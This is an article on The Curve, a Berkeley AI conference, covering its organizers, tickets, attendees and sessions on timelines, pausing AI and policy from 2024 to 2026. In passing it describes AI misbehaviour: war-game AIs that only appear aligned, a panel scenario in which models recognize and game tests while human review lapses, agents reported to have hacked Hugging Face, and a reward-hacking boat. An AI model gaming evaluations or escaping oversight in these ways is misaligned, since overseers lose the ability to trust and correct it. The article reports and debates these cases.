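# The Curve: the Berkeley conference on AI's disputed questions

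## Who runs The Curve and how the weekend works

The Curve is an annual conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in Berkeley, California. It took place in November 2024, October 2025 and October 2026, each time from a Friday to a Sunday. It focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The organizers hand-pick a few hundred people: staff of the big AI companies, researchers who fear what those companies are building, members of Congress, union leaders, economists, journalists and the occasional science fiction writer. They want people who disagree about AI to spend two and a half days talking to one another, and most of the event's rules, including who gets a ticket and who may quote whom, serve that goal.

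### Who disagrees with whom

An AI safety advocate thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and works to prevent it. The worst scenarios usually involve superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI faster and with few restrictions. Many call themselves "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lab staff aren't a separate camp, and many safety advocates work in the labs.

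People use "AI skeptic" for two different kinds of doubt. Some skeptics doubt that AI will become very powerful. Others may well expect powerful AI but doubt that it is very dangerous, which is roughly the accelerationist view. After the first Curve, the journalist Casey Newton made a related distinction in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024). He divided AI's critics into those who hold that it "is fake and sucks" and those who hold that it is "real and dangerous". The first group doubts AI's power. The second overlaps heavily with the safety advocates, and Newton associates it with people who build or study AI for a living. He counts himself in the second group, so his description of the first comes from an opponent.

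Participants also argue constantly about timelines, their estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Someone with short timelines might expect superintelligence within two or three years.

### Three editions

The first Curve ran from November 22 to 24, 2024. In *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, their appeal to sponsors, the organizers planned for 150 people, most of them by invitation, and promised to include advocates of safety, slowing down, open source and progress. In the end, 220 people attended, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), which announced the second conference.

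Rachel Weinberg founded and ran that first conference. Earlier in 2024, Manifest, a festival at the same Berkeley venue, had listed her on its team as a cofounder and software engineer at Manifund, a charitable funder. Manifund reported that in 2023 it had allocated $2 million to dozens of projects, primarily in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum of money. It is less clear how far Manifund itself supported the 2024 event. The sponsorship appeal listed Weinberg as the contact, at an address on the conference's own domain, and didn't mention Manifund. Her background in AI safety funding is relevant because the conference presents itself as common ground.

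Manifund openly co-hosted the second edition, on October 3–5, 2025, with the new Golden Gate Institute for AI. The hosts planned for 250 people, but Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble* and co-directs the nonprofit New_ Public, put attendance at about 350 in *What I Saw Around The Curve*. If he is right, each of the first two editions exceeded its planned attendance by at least 40%. The Institute alone hosted the third edition, on October 2–4, 2026, which drew "a few hundred" people according to *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026). Manifund still has ties to the conference, and its newsletter lists The Curve among the conferences for which Mox, a work and event space, hosts coworking and side events.

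The Curve has always been held at Lighthaven, a cluster of houses in Berkeley that its owners have converted into small meeting spaces. Many sessions take place in rooms the size of a living room. Manifest also met there, and the team behind the venue runs LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers of the rationalist community. That community has worried about AI for many years, so accelerationists who come to Lighthaven are outsiders there.

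### The Golden Gate Institute for AI

The Institute is a nonprofit think tank based in San Francisco and active since 2025, according to *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects. It was founded after the first Curve, and by its own account the conference partly inspired it. Its three founders are Steve Newman, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Weinberg. Newman, the chairman and president, co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs. Stinebrickner-Kauffman, the chief executive, has run a social impact venture fund and built a consulting practice that advises nonprofits on AI. Weinberg became director of events, though the sponsorship contact for 2026 was Meghan, whose title was "Director of The Curve".

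Newman explained the motive in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, an essay in Second Thoughts, which is now the Institute's newsletter. He had spent 40 years in technology and followed AI news daily, but could no longer make sense of it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario co-written by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, projected superintelligence in as little as three years. At about the same time, two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, gave a podcast interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at about the human level.) Newman thought these were two of the best sources on timelines, and they differed by a factor of ten. He feared that officials and executives who were just as confused would miss opportunities or blunder into disasters. He proposed a remedy he admitted was simple, which was to bring the right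 people together and prepare beforehand so that they would have something definite to discuss.

The Institute describes its work as convenings and accessible analysis. It hosts The Curve and smaller meetings, and draws on them to publish explanations of where experts differ and why. It has chosen four subjects: how fast AI will advance, what AI will do to the economy, how democratic institutions should adapt, and how to get AI's benefits. The Packard Foundation has given it $450,000 in core support, which funds the organization as a whole rather than the conference specifically.

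### Getting in

Golden Gate Institute for AI's 2026 conference page, *The Curve*, describes the event as invitation-only but also lists application deadlines, so applying means requesting an invitation. The organizers estimated that the 2025 form took two to ten minutes. People can also recommend a friend or colleague. The organizers choose among the candidates, seeking a mix of opinions, fields and "spheres of influence". Invitees have two weeks to pay for a ticket, or longer on request.

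The organizers also say that all participants should expect AI to be transformative, be actively trying to shape where it goes, be excellent in their own field, and be open to learning from one another. There is no test for any of these criteria, so the organizers rely a good deal on their own judgment.

The first requirement matters most. Read strictly, it excludes skeptics who think AI will fizzle but admits those who doubt that it is dangerous. It also admits some critics who sound like the first kind. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has called generative AI "wildly overhyped", yet he told Newton that he expects powerful AI to arrive by other methods. He is on the Institute's list of past participants. The rule saves the organizers time, since nobody has to spend Saturday defending the premise of the event. But because it selects for people who expect AI to change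 the world, the organizers can't claim that opinion at The Curve reflects informed opinion at large.

The demand for openness has a similar drawback. People say more when they trust the other guests to behave. But someone who would mainly express fury at the labs may never be invited, even though that fury is a real position that many people hold.

### What it costs and who pays

For 2026 the price depended on the type of ticket and the date of the application.

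| Ticket | Apply by July 1 | Apply by August 21 | Apply by September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $450 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Institutional | $750 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Supporter | $2,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

Every ticket covers seven meals, snacks and drinks, all sessions and 24-hour access to the venue. Ticket prices vary, so an employer or a donor can pay several times what a freelance writer pays for much the same weekend. The Institute tells applicants not to let cost stop them and offers further discounts, but it helps with travel only in rare cases. Travel costs are probably a bigger obstacle for a union organizer from Ohio than for a lab researcher from across the bay.

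Sponsors also provide some of the income. In 2024 the organizers sold a standard package for $10,000. A later price list from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, apparently for 2025 since it describes a conference of about 250 people, ranged from $8,000 to $80,000. The top package included a prime-time session on the main stage, an office-hours slot and twelve tickets, four of them VIP. Eight of the packages included a session: one at $80,000, three at $40,000 and four at $20,000. If all eight had sold as listed, sponsors would have paid $280,000 and received eight sessions and 42 tickets, or about one place in six. The Institute describes the packages as flexible, so the real figures may differ. It says the money lets people come who otherwise couldn't. That is a decent reason, and selling stage time is common at conferences, but it means that some sessions at this hand-picked event are on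 the program because a sponsor paid for them.

### Who comes

People from the AI labs have attended from the start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came in 2024, as did Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, took part in a debate on legal liability for AI models. He later advised the White House. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) mentions discussing economic growth with Eli Dourado in *AI #92: Behind the Curve*. Journalists there included Newton and Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*.

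More people from politics attended in 2025. Representative Sam Liccardo of California gave an interview on stage, as did Joe Allen, a writer who is aligned with Steve Bannon and opposes most of what the labs are doing. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke about schools. Researchers included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will absorb slowly, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center in Washington. Clark returned, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, gave a talk.

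The public attendee list for 2025 also included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; the science fiction writer Ted Chiang; and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists all four, but it combines the participants of 2024 and 2025.

For 2026 the Institute announced a still broader set of speakers:

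- **Labs:** Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Noam Brown of OpenAI
- **Congress and the states:** Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and officials from Utah, Maryland, New York and Tennessee
- **Labor:** April Verrett, president of the Service Employees International Union, and Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute
- **Investors:** Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz
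- **Writers and academics:** the historian and novelist Ada Palmer, the economist Tyler Cowen

Pariser's account places Toner and Newman at the event, which an announcement alone would not establish. It also mentions a session with Ro Khanna, the U.S. representative for part of Silicon Valley, who was not listed as a speaker on the conference page.

### Friday afternoon to Sunday evening

The organizers tell participants that conversation matters more than talks. They encourage people to skip sessions to continue a conversation, keep the venue open late into the night, and provide a list of participants so that a Senate staffer, for example, can find the interpretability researcher she wants to question. This suits an event whose guests already know each other's published positions. A private conversation at one in the morning, with no audience to perform for, may make progress that a panel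 doesn't.

No one sees the whole conference, because sessions run in parallel and the best talk of the weekend may happen on a couch. In *Bending the Curve*, Mowshowitz (2025) regrets missing a debate between the safety advocate Buck Shlegeris and the journalist Timothy B. Lee on whether AI agents will be hard to control, because he had chosen another session. He also missed Allen's interview, which drew the biggest crowd of the conference by Pariser's account. Mowshowitz and Pariser attended partly different sessions that weekend, so either account alone is incomplete.

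The sessions tend to be workshops, debates and fireside chats, which are informal interviews on stage. Most talks are followed by office hours, where people can question the speaker about a point for longer than a question period allows. This is useful for a talk like Toner's in 2025 on jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, because a listener might want to go through the cases one at a time.

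Much of the program comes from the participants. For 2025 the hosts invited proposals for any kind of session, including ideas the proposer would rather someone else carry out. They also held an open call for a demo fair, where people could show software, hardware, odd language model behavior, research posters, artwork or printed magazines at tables. The 2024 program included a panel on journalism, a screening of a documentary about the California AI safety bill SB 1047, and a question-and-answer session on the argument that AI will kill everyone.

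The strangest format is probably Kokotajlo's war game, which people played in 2024 and again, in some form, in 2025. Players act out an AI takeoff, a rapid climb in ability as AI systems improve themselves. Each player takes the part of a lab, a government or the AIs. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, doing what he thought its chief executive Sam Altman would do, until Altman lost a power struggle on a die roll and Mowshowitz had to play Elon Musk instead. Another roll settled whether the AIs had good values. In his game they did, and humanity came out fine; he thought a different roll would have ended badly. Because a die decided this, the outcome isn't evidence of how real AI systems will turn out. The game is more useful for showing players how hard it is to slow down when they believe a rival won't. Players also have to make decisions under pressure, which tests their opinions better than a panel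 does.

In 2025 there were also boards on which participants pinned their predictions, such as how large a change AI will bring compared with the internet or the discovery of fire. The boards were an easy way to see what participants thought, though not a rigorous one. Mowshowitz reported that only one person had placed AI as low as the internet. The man who set up the board then commented on Mowshowitz's post that he had placed that pin himself to show people they could add their own.

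### Who may quote whom

Some sessions are recorded for posting online, some are not recorded, and a dedicated track runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organizers include this track so that speakers can go beyond their public positions. For example, a lab executive can express doubts about her company's safety plan, or an official can criticize his administration's chip policy, without being quoted by name.

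The rule against identifying speakers limits what the public can learn from the conference. In October 2026 several speakers suggested that society may want to limit how intelligent AI systems are allowed to become, which could amount to a ban on superintelligence. Part of the background was the labs' reported progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human work. According to Newsroom America's *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), which summarizes a report in Platformer, the rule prevented Platformer from naming the speakers. Readers therefore miss most of what they would want to know, since a call for a cap would be major news from the head of a frontier lab but hardly news from a campaigner who has made it for years. No one can later hold the speakers to what they said, either.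 Pariser, who leaves many people unnamed for the same reason, offered to add the name of anyone who wanted credit.

Journalists apply like everyone else, whether or not they intend to write about the event, and by default those admitted wear a press badge so that other guests know who they are talking to. This means the organizers choose who covers them. Some of the people who write about the event also take part in it or have their work used by its organizers. Newton and Roose were both among the announced speakers for 2026, the organizers have used Roose's praise of the first edition in their publicity ever since, and Pariser's accounts ran in the Institute's own newsletter. Pariser is frank about his doubts, particularly about Anthropic, so the organizers hardly control what is written. But few of the available accounts come from anyone they didn't admit.

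A few recordings of talks exist. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, posted video of his 2025 talk on open models, which anyone can download and run, and he thanks the organizers for permission in Interconnects' *State of Open Models 2025*. A reader who came across Mowshowitz's account that year looked for recordings of earlier conferences on the organizers' site and YouTube, and reported finding none.

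## Sessions on how fast AI will advance and whether to slow it

Platformer's list of questions for the first Curve included when to expect AGI and whether to slow or speed up AI development. Participants have argued about both ever since, usually together, because a slowdown matters more if little time is left. At the 2024 conference, players in a war game tried to pause AI, but too late. By the third conference, more than a thousand lab employees had asked the U.S. government to help develop ways to pause AI.

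### 2024: a war game and a warning

Two groups played Kokotajlo's war game at the first conference. Roose watched most of a three-hour session and described it in *Is Intel Cooked?* (2024), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he hosts with Newton. The players moved through a series of dates two or three years ahead. At each date, they worked out what AI could do by then and responded in character. The player running Russia tried to steal the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of a leading American model. China spied too. The player acting as Elon Musk got Donald Trump to nationalize OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and put him in charge of all three. This struck Roose because some of the players take part in real discussions of these issues and didn't find the plot implausible.

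Mowshowitz, playing OpenAI, paid no more attention than he thought Altman would to alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. He did give his alignment team what they insisted on. At one point he and others tried to raise their worries with the president, but the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

As the AIs improved, the players handed them more and more decisions. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, not manipulate anyone, because any player who refused to delegate expected to lose to a rival who did. The game ended with a pause, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to work by then, and that the AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. The good ending depended on the alignment roll, which had given the AIs something close to true morality.

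He drew three lessons. The first was that the temptation to trust the AIs, and accept that everyone is doomed if they are misaligned, is even stronger than he had realized. The second was that if many possible futures go well as long as nobody ruins them, protecting those futures has to be a priority alongside rescuing the bad ones, and a player who can't win should try to halt the game. The third was that a lot depends on the order in which abilities arrive, especially when superhuman persuasion does.

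Mowshowitz had argued about persuasion that same weekend with people who took AGI seriously but thought the best human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible. He answered that an AI could start by imitating those persuaders, then take unlimited time to think and rehearse each conversation with simulated listeners. He admitted that this argument didn't convince anyone.

The first lesson is the most useful because the players chose to delegate without a die roll requiring it. Kokotajlo built the game around rapid progress and competing labs, though, so playing it can show where those assumptions lead but not whether they are true.

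Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for a couple of decades, held a session called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and took questions for about an hour. As Newton summarized his view on Hard Fork, Yudkowsky sees almost no scenario in which people build a superintelligence and it doesn't enslave, hurt or kill them, so they shouldn't build one. He told the room that running away to a cabin wouldn't help, because the AI could find you there. It might send a drone, he said, or you might start coughing one day and be dead within the week. This example addresses whether people could hide, but it doesn't establish that a superintelligence would want anyone dead, which is the step that many of his critics reject.

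The two hosts reacted differently. Newton gives Yudkowsky's community credit for correctly predicting, more than a decade ago, that neural networks would become very powerful. Roose thinks its members have raised false alarms. Some people feared that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would be dangerous, then said the same of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and he wants better evidence before he believes the next warning. Both hosts can be right, because Newton is judging predictions about how capable AI would become, while Roose is judging predictions about how soon it would do serious harm. Even Mowshowitz, who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, found that the session showed how much his views differ from Yudkowsky's.

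That year, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil* debated Kokotajlo and defended the "normal technology" view, which predicts a slower future. Newton said the debate felt to him like one between superintelligence in 2026 and superintelligence in 2028.

### 2025: uneven progress and human bottlenecks

Over the following year, many people who had forecast rapid AI progress lengthened their timelines. Mowshowitz noted at the second conference that some who had expected upheaval in 2027 or 2028 now thought it was several more years away. Toner and Lambert gave reasons to expect messier progress, though neither thought AI was about to stall.

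In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of her talk, Toner starts from her confusion about how AI models can keep getting better and still fail at things that look easy. In 2024, the best models answered around half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level problems that a web search won't solve, but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for employees. Claude set prices and took orders, but it showed little interest in an offer of $100 for $15 worth of drinks, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up their cost.

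Examples like these go out of date quickly, so the talk depends more on her reasons for expecting new ones. Developers can train a model intensively on math and code because the answers are easy to check, but nobody has an equally good signal for business strategy or for arranging three children's summer camps. It is also easier to give a model the context for some jobs than for others. A programmer can paste in a codebase, but a colleague of Toner's at Georgetown manages grants through clumsy portals and outdated documents, and by knowing whom to call for an exception. A military system also has an enemy trying to make it fail, unlike a scientist's AI assistant, which works among people who want it to succeed. Finally, many desk jobs include physical tasks, such as walking through a venue to plan an event.

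She argued against two common expectations. One is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that replaces an employee without the employer changing anything. The other is that once AI automates AI research, it will fix its own remaining weaknesses. She allowed that the people who expect this might be right. She also warned listeners not to conclude that the future will be dull. If abilities arrive unevenly, their order determines who gains power and who gets hurt. People who hope to use AI for safety research or cyberdefense should also push those uses now, in case AI is slow to get good at them.

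Mowshowitz agreed that jaggedness could give society substantial time to adjust, but less than one might hope, since he doesn't expect AI to stay below human level for very long in the areas that matter. People are jagged too, he added, but they keep learning and arrange the world around their weaknesses, which current AIs do less well. This is a good explanation of why jaggedness limits AI today, and it suggests that an AI able to learn on the job would be much less limited by it.

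Lambert spent the weekend debating timelines. He noticed that people had started to treat the sequence in *AI 2027* as the standard and argued mainly about the dates. In that sequence, AI automates research engineering, then research itself, and then perhaps progresses explosively. Lambert questioned the sequence in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*. A research engineer takes someone's idea, builds it and compares it with existing methods. Lambert expected AI tools to do 80–90% of that work within one to three years and to replace the engineer entirely in three to seven. But he didn't expect that within five to ten years AI would fully automate the researcher, who comes up with the ideas.

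The gap between those estimates matters because explosive progress requires taking people out of the research process altogether. To replace a researcher, an AI has to outperform that researcher working with AI. Lambert thinks scientists will test ideas far faster but won't have many more ideas, and will still need to convince their colleagues. Computing power will remain expensive. He guessed that labs would easily spend $200,000 a year per employee on AI tools. AI systems are also getting more complicated, with more software around each model, and he expects that to slow progress further.

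Over dinner, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, summarized Lambert's argument as a claim that better tools and the difficulty of adding computing power would roughly cancel out, leaving progress linear. Lambert thought the summary left out complexity. A reader of Interconnects replied that if AI is especially good at the engineering grind, it should also be good at handling complicated systems, and the bottleneck moves to ideas and computing power. Mowshowitz objected more broadly that projections like Lambert's don't account for how much everything speeds up once AI does most of the work. The reader's reply is stronger because it identifies which of Lambert's obstacles AI might overcome, though the shortage of ideas would remain.

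Lambert maintained his position in March 2026. In *Lossy self-improvement* he accepted that models would become central to building their successors, but argued that the more computing power and agents a lab adds, the more repetition and loss it gets. By that October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published blog posts describing their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Their posts make the long end of his range look less likely but don't refute him, since he had predicted heavy automation himself and disputed only the removal of the last human steps.

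### The summer before the third conference

By the time participants met again, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) lists the hack first among the events that brought fears of losing control of AI into national debate, along with an Anthropic researcher's resignation and insiders' alarming estimates of the chance of catastrophe. At The Curve, Pariser heard the leader of one AI lab say the hack had substantially increased his concern that the labs would lose control. In 2024 Roose had asked for better evidence than warnings, and a break-in at a real company provides some, although it is far less serious than the end of humanity.

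On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and more than 1,300 by October. The signatories ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but leave open when to use them. This request is narrower than the call to slow down described in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

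They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Anyone who had played Kokotajlo's game would recognize this reasoning. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whom the Institute had announced as a speaker for the third Curve.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had long argued for a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and pushes its rivals to compete on safety. He now thought this wasn't enough, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer.

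Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favorably. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't rebut his argument for slowing down.

### 2026: superintelligence "soon"

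Pariser reports that Toner told the third conference, "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." A year earlier she had preferred not to predict when AGI would arrive, because people mean such different things by the term. This time she proposed a definition and a date for a "minimum viable superintelligence." It would work with text, images, sound and so on, run for long periods without help, learn continuously, and delegate work to copies of itself. It would be far better than people at many things and faster at almost all of them. Its abilities could still be uneven, and it might be unable to braid a child's hair or teach someone a partner dance, but she doubted that such gaps would matter much.

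She suggested that reaching superintelligence would not require an extraordinary breakthrough and guessed that it would take five to ten years. Her two talks are compatible, since she argued in 2025 that AI would remain uneven and in 2026 that uneven AI could still be superintelligent. Her definition of superintelligence now includes continuous learning, one of the human advantages Mowshowitz had named in reply to her first talk. Many people at the conference expected superintelligence sooner than she did.

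A panel on monitoring and stopping recursive self-improvement began with a scenario for the following year. Early in 2027, AI agents write most of a lab's code while people design the experiments. By mid-year, the agents run most experiments and people read summaries. By the end of the year, the agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work. Tests become unreliable because the models recognize and increasingly game them, and the models' reasoning gets harder to inspect. Human reviewers stop saying no, though no one ever decides to hand over control.

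This is a serious challenge to Lambert's argument, though nobody seems to have presented it as one. He counts on people to slow the loop. In the scenario, people are still there, but they approve whatever they see, for much the same reason that the players delegated in 2024. An AI could end up running the research without matching a brilliant researcher if the lab was in too much of a hurry to check its work. Lambert could still be right that the research wouldn't then speed up explosively.

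The panel offered the scenario as a starting point for discussion rather than a forecast backed by evidence. But most of the people Pariser talked to seemed to accept the dates, and thought that without some change the cycle would begin in earnest within three to six months. A friend at a major lab heard a rival's alignment plan and told him it was basically the same as their own. The friend said everyone had a plan for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable one for after that.

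### A limit on intelligence

If the labs' plans run out that soon, one response is to stop before AI gets that far. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, called the proposed limit on intelligence the most striking idea he heard at the conference. The unnamed speakers who raised it gave few details. Newton worked out what a limit might involve from what AI executives have said and done elsewhere:

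- **A speed limit on self-improvement**, which Amodei has called for
- **Conditions on training and release** that tighten as models gain abilities, as in Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" and its rivals' versions
- **Restrictions on using the best models for AI research**
- **Limits on computing power**, or on how many copies of itself a system may run
- **A ban on releasing models above a certain level**, which he says is arguably in force already

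A speed limit would delay superintelligence, and a ban on release would not stop a lab from building a superintelligence and using it internally. Only a strict ceiling on what labs may train would amount to the ban on superintelligence that Newton thinks could result.

Anthropic features heavily on the list, and Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works there. The connection doesn't make him wrong, but it is relevant because Anthropic's chief executive is a leading voice in the debate he describes.

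He doesn't think anyone could enforce a limit yet. A single lab can't impose one on its competitors, nor a single country on the world, and the current U.S. government opposes the idea. Newton also says a lot depends on how people define and assess intelligence, and Toner's work shows why that is hard. A system that is superhuman at code but hopeless at summer camps has no single level of intelligence to cap. If models also learn to recognize tests, as in the panel's scenario, inspectors might not know when one has exceeded the limit.

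Some easier measures are available. Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has said it will follow. Congress could also give the labs an antitrust waiver so they can cooperate on safety, although that might help the biggest companies consolidate power. Newton inferred from the speakers' comments that they considered none of the existing proposals sufficient, including a "morally binding" safety accord that AI leaders had signed with President Trump the week before.

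The case against slowing down is much harder to find in accounts of the 2026 sessions. Golden Gate Institute for AI had announced Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy advisor for AI, as a speaker. Newton writes that the administration has gone back and forth between something close to licensing for the most capable models and urging American companies to go even faster. Krishnan would have been a natural person to answer the speakers who wanted a limit, but Newton's column doesn't mention him. Newton reports what "appears to be agreement" among speakers on the subject, but he doesn't say how many speakers he heard, and anyone who disagreed in a closed session would also be anonymous.

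Eight weeks after the conference, Amodei gave a figure for his speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. The blogger Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

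Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer extremely weak. He had compared Amodei's first essay to proposing to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when in his view the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. The waiting periods, at 14 days each, would then add 12 weeks.

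## Sessions on government, work and education

Many sessions at The Curve assume that people will still be running governments, companies and schools in ten years. Mowshowitz objected in 2025 that the speakers on democracy, privacy, jobs and fair access nearly always assumed, without saying so, that AI would stop improving near its current level. This is a serious objection to a forecast of economic growth, but it matters less in a dispute over who should write the rules for AI, because somebody has to settle that however fast the technology moves.

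### Washington, Sacramento and Brussels

The first Curve took place eight weeks after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Participants could watch a forthcoming documentary about the bill, in which Mowshowitz appears. They could also attend a panel on journalism, where he found that professional reporters' ideas of what they owe their sources and subjects differed greatly from his own.

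Many private conversations at the second conference were about federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on AI. Anton Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes a proposed "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal safety rules for frontier models and accelerationists would get rid of a wide range of state laws they detest. Few of the people he talked to would have turned it down, but many of them had been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047, and each camp suspected the other of planning to cheat. Representative Liccardo said in his on-stage interview that he expected some form of preemption to pass, though colleagues in tough races probably wouldn't vote for it.

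A discussion of White House AI policy, held under the Chatham House Rule, was diplomatic. The participants saw a lot of continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations and expected a large role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced models. One of them said that if the United States lost its lead in AI, it would probably be because it had failed to supply enough electricity, failed to bring in the best researchers, or sold away its advantage in chips.

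Mowshowitz thought the administration was making all three mistakes. It was canceling solar, wind and battery projects, making it harder to recruit talent, and seriously debating whether to sell Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China. But he thought Trump's AI Action Plan was unexpectedly good, so his main complaint was that the government's other decisions undercut its AI policy.

Those who worried about losing a lead assumed that the US was in a race. Liccardo held that if the US lost, China would write the rules. But one participant told Pariser that China was putting the vast majority of its efforts into robots, which promised more practical economic gains. If so, only the US was seriously racing to build superintelligence at the time.

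Another closed session was a Q&A on the EU's code of practice for frontier AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Mowshowitz later told the people involved that he thought companies might essentially ignore the law when it was inconvenient, because the consequences were too weak, but that it still did some good. The same worry applies to the American bargain, in which safety advocates would give up state laws in exchange for federal rules that the labs might not follow.

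A panel on democracy discussed how governments and activists could use AI themselves. One big lab had worked with human rights lawyers in the Philippines on a system that spots the chains of events that lead to killings. Half the lawyers' staff face murder threats. In Ukraine, officials use AI tools to award contracts without corrupt middlemen. Mowshowitz's objection is weak here, because these tools are useful even if AI improves a great deal.

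### Opponents on the right and left

Allen's interview in 2025 was about how the MAGA movement sees AI. He opposes AI, surveillance and especially transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Pariser describes Allen's point of view as Christian and somewhat apocalyptic, and thinks he was well received partly because few other speakers talked about AI in moral and spiritual terms. Mowshowitz was interested for the more practical reason that many people in the movement dislike AI and are in a position to influence the White House.

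Allen had a new argument by September 2026, when he debated the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale at an event for the American right in Dallas. According to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he called the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had already "broken out and invaded other companies." The break-ins did happen, as the Hugging Face hack shows. The comparison to immigrants appeals to his audience, but it doesn't explain how to contain AI agents.

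Pariser missed the 2026 session held by Khanna, a Democrat. Three days before the conference, Khanna was preparing a bill to regulate the industry that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

Khanna's case also rests on jobs. In December he told a shadow hearing, an unofficial session outside the normal committee process, that Congress must regulate and tax AI to stop it from wiping out jobs and worsening inequality. Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* quotes him saying that "whether we win or we lose, those risks could not be greater." Liccardo had stressed the danger of losing to China, and Khanna thinks winning is dangerous too. That is a reason to want a halt in both countries, but a ban passed by Congress would apply only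 in the United States.

### Clark's closing talk and the White House's reply

Clark gave the last talk of the 2025 conference and published it eight days later in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that we find real creatures when we do the same, and that we are sure to lose if we pretend otherwise. He complained that some people were spending tremendous sums to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He named nobody, but Pariser reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were launching a $100 million political fund to oppose AI regulation.

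The optimism in the title is about how far the technology will go. Clark had watched for a decade as more computing power produced abilities nobody had designed, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He said developers grow these systems more than they make them, and don't fully understand the result.

His fear starts from an experiment that he and Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It kept circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Clark said there was no difference between that boat and a language model trained to be helpful. This goes too far, because the experiment shows that an AI can earn its reward in a way its designers didn't want, but not how often a language model will do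 so or how much harm will follow. Clark was also afraid because AI systems had begun to write parts of their successors, and he couldn't rule out that they would one day have their own ideas about how to design those successors.

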